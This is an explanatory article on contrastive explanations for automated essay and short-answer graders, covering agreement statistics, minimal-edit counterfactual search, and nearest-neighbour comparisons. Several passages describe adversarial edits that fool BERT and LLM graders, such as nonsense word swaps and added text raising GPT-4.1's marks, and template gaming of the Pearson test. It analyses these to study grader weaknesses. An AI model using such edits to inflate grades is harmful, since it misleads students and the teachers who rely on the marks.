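# Contrastive explanations for automated grading decisions: what they can and cannot reveal about a model's reasoning

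## How automated graders work and what it means to explain a grade by contrast

Automated graders are programs that mark written work such as essays, short answers and exam scripts. They usually return a number, and a student who receives a 3 out of 6 tends to ask why it was not a 4. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the work received one grade rather than another, most often by identifying a change that would have altered the result. How to produce such an explanation, and how far to trust it, depends a good deal on the kind of grader.

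### Three kinds of grader

The oldest kind of automated grader scores an essay from features that can be counted. In 1966 Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade used linear regression to predict the mark a human would give from a weighted sum of word counts, sentence lengths and punctuation. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to this system. Its descendants take the same approach with more features and better statistics. ACT, the American college-admissions testing company, has one called CRASE5. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes how the engine computes 39 features of an essay and feeds them to a gradient-boosted regression (a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). ACT's researchers fitted the model to 8,862 essays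 that people had already marked. Since October 2022, versions of this engine have supplied one of the two marks on essays in a growing number of ACT's testing programmes.

CRASE5 computes a decimal, such as 3.589, and cut scores determine which grade it becomes. Cut scores are the points on the scale where one grade changes to the next. ACT sets them by matching percentages. If the first human marker gave 4 percent of the training essays a 1, then the lowest 4 percent of the predictions become 1s, and so on up the scale. Whether 3.589 counts as a 3 or a 4 therefore depends on how many essays the human markers gave each grade, and the wording of the rubric (the marking scheme) affects this only through their marking habits. For a grader like this, asking "why 3 and not 4?" means asking about the single cut score between those grades and what kept the decimal below it.

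Fine-tuned language models do not use hand-chosen features. Developers take a model such as BERT, which Google researchers trained on a large body of general text, and train it further on marked essays to predict the mark. The model forms its own unnamed internal features during training.

Some providers want the benefit of a language model without its opacity. The Duolingo English Test has separate features for content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar. One of them, a coherence rating from 0 to 6, comes from a fine-tuned language model. The technical manual (Duolingo, 2025) also lists features such as the share of advanced words and the average depth of the sentences' grammatical trees. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) explain in *Inside the Scorer* that the point of this design is to let a language model's rating influence the overall score only through that one feature.

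School systems also use graders trained on marked work. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that computers score roughly three-quarters of the written answers in Texas's state tests. In the article, Harvard education professor Andrew Ho rejects the idea that people are "casually throwing student responses into ChatGPT". The state's education agency trains its engines on 3,000 human-scored essays, according to The Austin Chronicle.

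The newest automated graders are large language models (LLMs) like ChatGPT, which can mark an essay from a short instruction alone. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) told each model that it was an expert essay rater, gave it the official rubric and the essay but no marked examples, and required a whole-number score from 1 to 6 with a written rationale. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI currently enters university marking most often through staff prompting general-purpose models directly. Assessment companies also use LLMs. No More Marking had used AI judges for a year by April 2026, when *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reviewed the results. An LLM can supply a written explanation with its mark, but this does not by itself solve the problem of explaining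 the grade.

### How well graders agree with human markers

Most evidence on the quality of these graders comes from comparing their marks with human marks. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which weights each disagreement between two markers by the square of its size, so a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. It then divides the weighted total by the total expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each grade, and subtracts the result from 1. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, the testing industry asks for at least 0.70 before putting a grader into use.

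| Grader | Work | QWK, grader with human | QWK, human with human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASE5, 39 features | 5,128 ACT essays on topics absent from training | 0.82–0.85 | 0.81–0.83 | Wood and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned language models | US school essays (the ASAP 2.0 collection) | 0.78–0.80 | 0.745 | Rangel and Davalos, citing earlier work |
| 18 open-weight LLMs with a rubric prompt | 1,000 essays from the same collection | 0.27–0.60 | 0.745 | Rangel and Davalos |
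| Claude Fable 5.1 with a rubric prompt | 50 of those essays | 0.75 | 0.745 | Rangel and Davalos |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, best result at each university | 608 psychology assignments | 0.62, 0.42 and 0.35 | no second marks | Corsi and colleagues |

Graders fitted to local marks agree with human markers about as well as human markers agree with one another. Models given only a rubric prompt mostly agree less well. The best proprietary models may have closed the gap, but with only 50 essays, the plausible range for Claude Fable 5.1 is 0.59 to 0.85. Results for prompted models also vary widely between settings. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies, most of them of older GPT models, and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) report similar unevenness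 between structured questions, essays and scientific plots. Corsi and colleagues kept the models and the general form of the prompts fixed, yet the best QWK fell by nearly half when they moved from Cambridge to Manchester Metropolitan.

Agreement between human markers, the standard of comparison, also varies widely. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between first and second markers of psychology degree work that range from 0.47 to 0.93. On rank order, the strongest model at Cambridge (0.67) is well within that range, and the models at the other two universities are near the bottom of it or below.

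Even high agreement does not show how a grader reached its marks. Corsi and colleagues point out that two assessors can converge on a mark while weighing entirely different evidence. Rangel and Davalos tested a clear example, a grader whose only input was the number of words in the essay, with cut scores learned from 100 marked essays. It reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than all 18 of the open-weight LLMs as prompted and just below the industry threshold. Duolingo's writing scores correlate with human ratings at 0.85, against 0.87 between humans (these are Pearson correlations, which measure association and not agreement). In its manual, Duolingo infers from this that the automated scorers attend to the same qualities as the human raters and weight them equally. The correlation does not establish this, although the scorers may well track the right qualities, since their developers built the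 features to do so.

Prompted LLMs give too many marks near the middle of the scale, and this error affects how contrastive questions should be answered. In the tests by Rangel and Davalos, 97 percent of the models' marks were 2s, 3s or 4s, against 85 percent of the human marks, and essays that humans had scored 6 received a 4.00 on average. Corsi and colleagues found the same pattern on the British percentage scale. A team member quoted in the University of Cambridge's account of the work said that the models are least accurate at the boundaries between degree classes. ai@cam, Cambridge's AI programme, puts agreement on the degree class at between 35 and 63 percent, depending on the university. If a grader almost never awards a 6, an accurate answer to "why not a 6?" is mostly about that tendency and only slightly about the essay.

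### Why this grade rather than that one

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that many why-questions have the form "why P rather than Q?" P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what did not. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) build a logical framework partly on Lipton's account, in which a good answer contrasts the causes of P with the absence of corresponding causes of Q. Such an answer leaves out whatever the two cases have in common. In their example, saying that an animal cannot fly does not help explain why it is a cat rather than a dog.

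Psychologists reached a similar view by studying conversation. Denis Hilton held, also in 1990, that explaining something means exchanging information with a person who is puzzled by it, and that "every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it". Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, connect this with the ordinary rules of conversation. Any event has far more causes than anyone wants to hear about, and a cooperative speaker gives the right amount of relevant information. The contrast the listener has in mind determines which causes are relevant. Tim Miller's 2019 survey brought this work to the attention of AI researchers, along with the finding that people often prefer an explanation by comparison even when they haven't asked for a comparison.

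Grades suit contrastive explanation well because the other grades on the scale serve as foils. Suppose a student writes a 400-word essay on driverless cars and gets a 3 out of 6. If the student asks why it didn't get a 4, the answer may be that it lists facts from the reading without arguing from them. If the student asks why it didn't get a 2, the answer is that it takes a clear position and sticks to it. Neither answer would explain the other contrast, even though the essay and the grade are the same in both.

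The same thing shows up in arithmetic. Rangel and Davalos went on to build a better grader out of their poor ones, by combining the average mark *m* from three LLMs with the length of the essay. With 100 human-scored essays to fit it on, the combination reached a QWK of 0.758. In one of their fits the underlying score was

*s* = −6.91 + 0.57 × *m* + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

with a cut score of 2.52 between grades 2 and 3 and one of 3.43 between grades 3 and 4. If all three LLMs give the driverless-car essay a 3, then *s* comes to about 3.1, which is a 3. For a 4 the essay would have needed roughly another hundred words, with the LLM marks unchanged, or else a 4 from two of the three LLMs. To sink to a 2 at the same LLM marks, it would have had to shrink to about 260 words. The essay is a good deal nearer to a 4 than to a 2, and the bare grade conceals that.

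Students also ask why they got a 3 when a friend got a 4. Here the foil belongs to another piece of work. Geibinger and colleagues call a contrast between two objects, like this one, an O-contrast, and a contrast between two properties of a single object a P-contrast. Two real essays differ in hundreds of ways, any of which might explain the gap between their grades, whereas someone who alters a single essay can try to change one thing.

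In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell applied that last idea to automated decisions in general. They proposed telling people the smallest change in their circumstances that would have produced a different decision. For example, a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 might explain that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The altered case is the counterfactual. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or act differently next time, whether or not the law gave them a right to an explanation, and they supplied a formula for finding the smallest change. The method is attractive because it only requires running the system again on altered inputs, not looking inside it.

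For a grade, the counterfactual is an altered version of the work, such as the driverless-car essay at 500 words. Stating it answers only half of Lipton's question, because it identifies something that would have produced the 4 but not what secured the 3. Logicians who work on explanation treat the missing half as a separate problem, which is to find the sufficient reason. This is the smallest set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever else about the case might change. In the example, the sufficient reason for the 3 is that the essay received three LLM marks of 3 and is 400 words long.

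### What people want when they ask for the reasoning

Someone who asks for the reasoning behind a grade may be asking any of four questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

They may want to know what the output depends on. This is a question about behaviour, and one can test it by changing the work and running the grader again. For the driverless-car essay, the output depends on the word count and the three LLM marks, and those marks depend on whatever features of the essay would have changed them if altered. Counterfactuals address this question directly.

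Or they may want to know what happens inside the grader. In the combined grader, the final step is a line of arithmetic that anyone can check, but each of the three LLM marks comes from a network with billions of parameters. What happens inside can matter even when the grader's behaviour looks fine. For example, a grader might return separate marks for grammar and organisation that both come from one overall impression, a fault called the halo effect in human markers.

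Teachers probably more often want to know whether the rubric supports the grade, which is a question of justification. A teacher could use the essay and the rubric to write a sound defence of the 3 without knowing how the grader arrived at it. The defence would be just as sound if the 3 had come from a die roll. It would not mention the missing hundred words, because an essay test is not meant to measure length itself.

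Whether the grade is right is a separate question. Testing specialists discuss it as test validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will all agree on the score, but it will reveal very little about how well the student writes. A complete account of how a grade was produced doesn't establish that it is right either. In one of Rangel and Davalos's examples, each of the three LLMs gave a 610-word essay a 3. The formula turned those marks into an *s* of 3.68 and a grade of 4, while the human score was 5. Every step from the LLM marks to the 4 can be inspected, but inspecting them doesn't show which of the two grades the student deserved.

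### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the grader's decision depended on. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "You needed another hundred words" is a faithful explanation of the 3 from the combined grader, though most English teachers would think it a bad reason for a grade. "You list facts without arguing from them" is plausible because it sounds like something a good marker would write, and it may even be true of the essay. But readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether the grade depended on it.

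This gap is especially easy to miss with prompted LLMs, because they are best at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding prose. Huang and colleagues warn that even when a model's rationale plausibly suggests that it applied the rubric's criteria separately, it may not have done so. A report on the Duolingo test, which Huang and colleagues cite, concedes that finding out why a grader gave a particular mark is substantially harder for an end-to-end system, which goes straight from text to score, than for one built from named features.

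That advantage applies only to faithfulness, though. One of the grammar features in Duolingo's manual is the mean depth of the sentences' dependency trees, which measures how deeply phrases nest inside one another. A provider could truthfully tell a test taker that a higher value would have raised the score, but few test takers would find that convincing, and even fewer would know what to write differently.

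## Searching for the smallest change that alters the grade

For the driverless-car essay, a little arithmetic was enough to find the missing hundred words, because the last step of that grader is a one-line formula. Most graders offer no such shortcut, and a program has to search for the change. Let *x* be the student's work, *f* the grader and *y′* the foil, the grade the student is asking about. The program looks for an altered version of the work, *x′*, that solves this problem:

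minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

Here *d* measures the distance between two pieces of work. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same definition for tasks with two possible outputs, where any change of output is enough. On a six-point scale, the foil must be named, because an edit that drops an essay from a 3 to a 2 changes the grade without answering "why not a 4?"

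An edit is valid if it meets the condition, and the shortest valid edit is the minimal edit. The formula does not require the work to get better, so an adversarial edit, which raises the grade without improving the work, satisfies it as well as a genuine correction does.

### A toy grader

Suppose a grader computes

*score* = 1.0 + 0.005 × words + 0.8 × supported claims − 0.05 × errors

and awards a 4 to anything at or above a cut score of 3.5. An essay with 300 words, one supported claim and six errors gets 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 3.0, which is half a point short. Another 100 words would bring it to exactly 3.5. A second supported claim would bring it to 3.8. Correcting all six errors would bring it only to 3.3, so a teacher who told the student that mistakes had cost them the 4 would be wrong about this grader. (The errors do matter a bit. With all of them gone, 40 more words would be enough.)

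Whether the 100 words or the extra claim is the smaller change depends on how one compares words with claims. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's proposal to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, roughly the distance of a typical case from the median. If a typical essay in the batch lies 80 words and one claim from the median, the 100 words count as 1.25 and the claim as 1, so the claim is the minimal edit. If the typical deviation in length is 125 words instead, the 100 words count as 0.8 and become the minimal edit. The minimal edit can therefore change with the other candidates' essays, even when the essay and the grader stay the same.

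In practice, programs often replace the strict condition with a penalty. They minimise

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *f* now returns the raw score and *y′* is the score to reach, and they raise the weight λ until the result is close enough to the target. This lets a program approach the target in small steps, but it also treats every feature as continuous. In the toy case the cheapest way to close the gap would be 0.625 of a supported claim, which no student can write.

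The formula also holds everything else fixed, which students can't do when they write more. This student makes an error every 50 words, so another 100 words would bring two more errors and a score of 3.4, which is too low for a 4. The student would need about 125 more words. "A hundred more words would have earned a 4" is true of the grader, but it poorly predicts what would happen if the student wrote them.

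### Searching through text

A program can try every combination of three numbers, but it can't try every edit to a text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 12 million ways to replace one word of a 400-word essay and about 72 trillion ways to replace two, nearly all of them nonsense. A search therefore needs a way to choose where to edit and a source of replacements that read like normal writing.

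*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a method that uses the gradients of the model under study to guide its edits. These gradients measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing a given word changed slightly. A second language model, the editor, writes the replacements. The paper tests the method on models that classify film reviews, sort newsgroup posts by topic and answer reading-comprehension questions. On film reviews, the method reversed every classification while changing 17 to 19 percent of the words on average.

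Filighera, Tschesche and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Generating Counterfactual Examples as Automatic Short Answer Feedback*, adapted MiCE to grading. They hoped to show students who answered wrongly the closest correct version of their answer, in their own words. Their opening example is a question about how plucking a rubber band harder affects the volume of the sound. The student wrote that the band vibrates more and the sound gets lower. The counterfactual keeps the vibration but makes the sound louder, which is the correction a good teacher would make.

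The graders were BERT models that the team had fine-tuned on three collections of marked answers: SciEntsBank (American schoolchildren on science), Beetle (undergraduates on basic electrical engineering) and SAF (undergraduates on computer networks). Each grader read the student's answer next to a reference answer and called it correct, incorrect or, depending on the collection, partially correct or contradictory. To train the editor, the team blanked out between 20 and 55 percent of an answer at random and had the model restore the missing words, with the reference answer in view. The search then went through these steps for each wrong answer:

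1. **Locate.** A gradient method scores every word in the answer for its influence on the grader's output.
2. **Mask.** The program blanks out the most influential stretches, in four versions that remove 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent of the answer.
3. **Refill.** The editor writes seven fillings for each version, which makes 28 candidates.
4. **Regrade.** The grader scores all of them, and the program keeps the one with the highest probability of "correct".
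5. **Repeat.** If that probability is above the grader's threshold, the search stops. Otherwise the program starts another round, up to a maximum of four.

Any edit this procedure finds will be short, but it may not be the shortest possible, because the editor samples its fillings at random and the program tries only four amounts of masking. Ross and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in the original procedure, where part of an edit might have been enough to change the output. They attribute this to the computation required, since each round after the first takes 180 passes through the model under study. Kalyvas and colleagues likewise warn against reading "close to the original" as "closest of all possible texts".

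Filighera and colleagues compared four ways of producing the altered answer. For labelled infilling, the team trained the editor on all the students' answers with their class labels, so that a user could later request a "correct" or "partially correct" version. For label-free infilling, they trained it on correct answers only. Polyjuice, a general-purpose rewriting model, makes preset types of change, such as negating a sentence or shuffling the things it mentions, without guidance from the grader. The fourth method was a paraphraser trained to turn one correct answer into another, which the team then tested on incorrect answers to see whether it would produce correct ones.

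The flip rate in the table is the share of answers that the grader changed to "correct" after the edit, excluding those it had already graded correct. The edit distance is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original answer. Both are averages over two test sets and two kinds of wrong answer.

| Method | SAF: flip rate, distance | Beetle: flip rate, distance | SciEntsBank: flip rate, distance |
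|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 81%, 2.22 | 76%, 10.13 | 70%, 1.68 |
| Label-free infilling | 24%, 0.15 | 56%, 2.37 | 28%, 0.15 |
| Labelled infilling | 22%, 0.13 | 41%, 0.37 | 29%, 0.15 |
| Polyjuice | 4%, 0.02 | 2%, 0.14 | 3%, 0.12 |

The paraphraser changes the grade most often, but it makes more edits than the original answer had words (on Beetle, ten times as many), so it is writing a different answer. Polyjuice stays close to the original and almost never changes the grade. Infilling looks like the useful compromise, since on SAF and SciEntsBank it flips about a quarter of the wrong answers by changing roughly one word in seven. On SAF it also flips partially correct answers more often than incorrect ones, as one would expect if the edits were repairing the answers, but the incorrect groups contained only eight and nine answers.

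### What an expert made of the edits

The edits rarely corrected the answers. Filighera and colleagues gave 106 successful edits from SAF to a computer-networks expert who had helped mark the original data. SAF includes a written reason for every mark, so the expert only had to decide whether each edit had fixed the known mistake. In 103 cases it hadn't, and the grader had accepted an answer that was still wrong. Two of the three real corrections came from the paraphraser, which had reproduced the reference answer. The methods that edited the student's own text made at most one real correction in 47 edits.

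Some of the edits made no sense. In one answer the editor changed "the issue with this case" to "the issue with this narcotic", and the grader changed the grade to "correct". The paraphraser invented arithmetic about bits per second and "processing tables", and this passed too. Other edits left one of the editor's internal placeholder symbols in the middle of a sentence. A few edits were better than the overall result suggests. One replaced a vague remark about putting additional information in a packet with a correct statement of how extension headers extend the fixed IPv6 header. The answer as a whole was still wrong, so it counts among the 103, but a student could have learned something from it.

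Only one expert reviewed the cases, in one subject, and a second expert might have disagreed about some of them. But the result of 3 out of 106 would still be low unless the two disagreed about a great many cases.

The result was so lopsided partly because the graders were weak. The SAF grader was correct on 77 percent of new answers to familiar questions and 53 percent of answers to new questions, so it would accept plenty of wrong answers. The search made the problem worse. Only a few wordings will correct a misconception about packet headers, but any of the grader's mistakes can change the grade. With up to 28 candidates a round for up to four rounds, the program has as many as 112 chances to hit on one of those mistakes. It keeps whatever the grader rates highest, so it tends to select the grader's errors.

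Ross and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from contrastive edits by their purpose. An adversarial example is meant to make the model wrong, while a contrastive edit only has to change the output, whether or not the new output is right. That is a fair distinction between the two research programmes, but it doesn't help with a particular edit. Only someone who knows about networks can tell whether the edit repaired the answer or fooled the grader, because the grader's output is the same in both cases.

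### Newer editors and newer graders

The Darmstadt experiment is dated, since few people would build a new short-answer grader on BERT in 2026 or pair it with an editor of that generation. Editors have certainly improved since then. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) also hope to show students a better version of their own work, and they cite the Darmstadt paper on how much remains to be done before classrooms can use such methods.

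A language model chooses each word by scoring every candidate, adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest total. McNichols and colleagues work backwards from a student's finished text to a set of noise values that would have led the model to write exactly that text. Then they change the instructions to ask for a higher score on one rubric criterion and run the model again with the same noise. Where the new instructions make little difference, the model tends to reproduce the student's own words. A parameter called β scales the noise, and raising it keeps the rewrite closer to the original. The team also trained the model on marked student writing to favour texts with the requested score over texts with other scores.

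To check validity, they had a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini mark the rewrites and used QWK to measure how well its marks agreed with the requested scores. On summaries by American schoolchildren the method reached 0.67, against 0.18 for the same small model with a plain instruction to edit minimally. On essays by learners of English it reached 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted with examples of each score, reached 0.48. Four people with experience of teaching English then rated rewrites of 50 summaries each. They scored the improvement at 2.58 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, and scored rewrites from the plain instruction about the same. These ratings aren't directly comparable with the expert's verdicts on SAF, because improving a summary is easier than correcting a wrong fact. Still, the raters evidently thought the rewrites were better than the originals, which the networks expert almost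 never did.

However, the similarity between the rewritten summaries and the originals averaged only 0.39, where 1 means identical text, so about 60 percent of the characters changed. With that many changes, almost any of them could be the reason for a higher mark. The model also learned what good summaries look like from work that people had marked, rather than by searching for a particular grader's weak points. This is probably why its output is so much more sensible than "this narcotic". It also means that the output is mostly evidence about good summaries, and only slight evidence about why a particular grader gave a particular mark.

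Graders have also improved, at least against the old tricks. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that marks short written answers to workplace and classroom dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses GPT-5-series models to extract features from each answer and a regression to weigh them. They altered 545 answers in several ways and scored them again. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 test in which the same trick raised an older kind of grader's scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77 percent longer but did not change the average. Pairing answers with a question that tested a different skill lowered the average to 1.69. The only addition that raised scores was a stock sentence about approaching the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational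 way, which added 0.17 of a point.

Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only one system. More importantly, they chose their additions in advance. A search tries a hundred edits and keeps whichever one works, so a grader that resists padding and repetition may still have many weak points that a search could find. Neither they nor McNichols and colleagues ran a Darmstadt-style search against a modern grader and asked an expert to check the results, which is the experiment one would most like to see.

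Adversarial edits do still work on some LLM graders. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave 100 school essays an average of 6.43 more points out of 27 after text was added to raise their marks.

Thousands of test takers collectively run this kind of search too, in a slower loop of editing and regrading. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens with the Pearson Test of English, whose results can decide a job, a university place or a visa. Some candidates memorise templates, which are ready-made essays full of advanced vocabulary and linking phrases, with gaps for the topic. They compare notes online after seeing their scores, and influencers and test-preparation companies promote the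 templates that seem to work.

Pearson built a detector for essays that rely heavily on templates. On 106 test essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that did, with no false positives. After each new version went into use, detection rates jumped, then fell as candidates moved to new templates and forums reported that the "algorithm had changed". But online advice changed too, and more and more videos now tell candidates to write about the actual question, put more than single words in the gaps and get their grammar right. By making the easy tricks fail, Pearson seems to have brought the easiest remaining way to raise a score somewhat closer to writing a better essay.

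### What an adversarial edit is good for

An adversarial edit is a bad correction, but it is accurate evidence about the grader. If replacing "case" with "narcotic" changes the grade, then the grade of that answer depended on that word, however sensible a commentary about packet headers may sound. In the terms introduced earlier, the edit is faithful without being plausible, and it usually points to a defect in the grader.

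The best demonstration comes from the film reviews. MiCE turned one positive verdict negative by changing the rating at the end of a glowing review from 7/10 to 4/10 and leaving the praise intact. A single edit is weak evidence, but Ross and colleagues also collected the 902 edits that changed no more than about 5 percent of a review, and counted which words MiCE had removed or inserted more often than their ordinary frequency would predict. When the target was a negative verdict, the words removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". The model's verdicts evidently depended on the score at the end of the review and, at least some of the time, disregarded the rest of the text.

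Developers of graders can use the same method. Filighera and colleagues suggest that teachers could look through adversarial edits for a grader's critical weaknesses before relying on it. They suggest that the nonsense about processing tables, for example, may show that the grader cannot judge mathematical expressions. They also propose adding such edits, with correct grades, to the training data to make the next grader harder to fool.

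The search is imprecise, so an edit may include changes that didn't affect the grade. If the editor refilled a stretch of six words and the grade changed, perhaps only one of the six mattered. Restoring the original words one at a time and regrading would show which replacements the new grade depends on. This takes only a handful of extra runs, few compared with the search itself.

As advice to a student, the same edit is useless or worse. A student who asks why an answer was wrong wants to know about networks, and "narcotic" has nothing to do with networks. If the student followed the advice, the answer would get worse while the grade went up, and the gain would last only until somebody fixed the grader. Publishing such edits as feedback would also save template sellers the work of finding them. Friendlier phrasing, such as "try to vary your vocabulary here", would only add a misleading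 explanation to a bad edit.

The toy grader shows that plausible edits can cause the same trouble as absurd ones. Its formula gives the same credit for a hundred words of new argument as for a hundred words of padding. A student told to write a hundred more words may well choose padding, since it's quicker.

### Drawing on other candidates' answers

One way to keep nonsense out of a counterfactual is to choose it from answers that people have already written. The optimisation problem stays the same, except that *x′* must come from this collection. Keane and Smyth call the most similar existing case with a different outcome a nearest unlike neighbour. They illustrate it with an app that estimates whether a drinker is fit to drive. The app classifies an 80-kilogram man who has had six units in an hour on an empty stomach as over the limit. The helpful comparison is another man of the same weight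 who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit. Because the second man is in the records, his case is known to be possible.

For a grade, this would mean showing a student the most similar answer by another candidate that received the next grade up. Real answers to a networking question are unlikely to be about narcotics. If people have also marked the stored answers, a provider can use only those that both the automated grader and a human marker gave the higher grade. This excludes most answers that the automated grader wrongly gave the higher grade. A search over invented text has no comparable safeguard, because nobody has marked the invented answers.

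*MADRAG* (2026) describes a system that scores essays through a debate between LLMs. For a given rubric criterion, the system retrieves the stored essay closest in meaning to the new one at each score level. If an essay might deserve a 3 for organisation, the system also retrieves the most similar essays that received a 2 and a 4. It uses these essays as scoring examples rather than explanations, but a contrastive explanation would need the same ones. The system also records when it has no suitable essay at some score level.

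Gaps like that may be common, because good neighbours are scarce. Keane and Smyth took 20 standard datasets and compared every case with every case on the other side of a decision. They counted a pair as good if the two cases differed in no more than two features, on the theory that people learn best from contrasts that simple. In 17 of the 20 datasets the share of good pairs rounds to zero, and only one reached 1 percent. Counting pairs is a harsh test, since with 500 cases on the other side, a share of 1 percent would still give each case five good neighbours on average. They also required exact matches, so two nearly equal measurements counted as different, but allowing a tolerance of 1 percent made little difference. The datasets are tables with between 4 and 60 columns, whereas two essays on the same question can differ in almost every sentence. Short answers should have more good neighbours,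 since thousands of pupils writing one line each about a rubber band will produce many nearly identical answers.

Keane and Smyth get around the shortage by borrowing a difference instead of a whole case. Their program finds a good pair elsewhere in the data, identifies the features that differ between the two cases, and changes the current case in the same way, using feature values that occur in real cases. It then runs the model on the new case to get its outcome. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) continues this work and calls such counterfactuals endogenous, because their feature values come from the data. The method is easy enough to apply when the features are columns like "units drunk". With essays, someone must first decide what the features are, and a sentence that made one student's argument work may make no sense in another's. The new case is also invented, so only the automated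 grader's output supports its grade.

Two answers can also be close in meaning because they cover the same topic, yet differ in the ways that matter for the grade. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) makes a related point about comparisons in general, using the example of a journal that receives a B because a similar journal has one. The editor may ask whether the two are really so alike, or whether they differ enough to justify an A. Students can raise the same objection when their work is compared with someone else's. And as with the friend's essay that got a 4, nobody can tell which of the many differences led to the higher grade, so the example is believable but gives the student a less precise reason.

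Finally, the nearest higher-scoring essay by a real candidate could easily be a template rather than an honest answer. Many essays written for the Pearson Test of English are templates, which spread because the early ones worked. Checking against human marks is only a limited safeguard. Samant and colleagues report that human raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they see it, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words several times.

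## Why one grade has many correct explanations

To search for the nearest piece of work that gets another grade, someone has to decide what counts as near. The toy grader's essay is half a point short of a 4, and either another supported claim or another 100 words would raise it to a 4. The claim is the nearer change if one claim counts as much as 80 words, but the extra words are nearer if it counts as much as 120. The choice of explanation therefore depends on a number that isn't used in the grading.

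Both explanations are true because the grader would give either altered essay a 4. But a student told about the words will probably write more, while one told about the claim will look for evidence.

The result changes with the distance measure. If distance is the number of words inserted, adding a claim that takes 25 words to state and support is a much smaller change than adding 100 words of padding, but if distance is the number of features changed, the two tie. Seven combinations of extra words and corrected errors also reach exactly 3.5 without a new claim, ranging from 100 words and no corrections to 40 words and six corrections. The usual scaling by median absolute deviation can fail too. If more than half the essays in a batch contain exactly one supported claim, the deviation for claims is zero, so the formula divides by zero and someone has to choose a substitute.

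Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call scaling of this kind somewhat arbitrary. One lender's data might make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it $10,000, so the two could explain the same refusal differently. Barocas et al. would rather measure how hard a change is for the person who has to make it. That is sensible, but the difficulty varies from person to person. A fluent writer who knows little about the topic will find the 100 words easy, while a well-read student who is still learning English may find the claim easier.

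Another kind of explanation comes from American credit law, which requires lenders to state the main reasons for a refusal. Official guidance suggests looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified. Suppose the essays that only just got a 4 from the toy grader average 340 words, 1.1 supported claims and one error. Compared with them, this essay loses 0.20 on length, 0.08 on claims and 0.25 on errors. It falls furthest behind on errors, even though correcting all of them would still leave it with a 3. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation like this justifies the decision rather than offering advice, as a counterfactual does.

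### How the explanations fit together

If a decision depends on a fixed list of features, logicians can describe all its explanations at once using two kinds of set. A change set contains features such that changing them could produce the other result. A sufficient set contains the features of a sufficient reason, which are enough to guarantee the actual result. Both kinds are minimal, meaning that a set stops working if it loses any feature.

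Suppose the toy grader's essay is limited to 350 words. The student can now gain at most 0.25 from length and 0.30 from correcting errors. Both gains together are enough to raise the grade, but neither is enough alone.

| Change sets (could produce a 4) | Sufficient sets (rule out a 4) |
|---|---|
| claims | claims and length |
| length and errors | claims and errors |

An essay with one claim and 300 words reaches only 3.3 even if it has no errors, and an essay with one claim and six errors reaches only 3.25 even if it has 350 words. So each set on the right is enough on its own to explain why the essay missed the 4.

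Each column determines the other. Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every change set. Otherwise the student could leave the sufficient set alone, alter the change set and get a 4, which a sufficient set rules out by definition. Conversely, if a set overlaps every change set, the features outside it contain no complete change set, so altering them can't produce a 4. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that overlap, or "hit", every change set, and the same holds the other way round. Logicians call this minimal hitting set duality.

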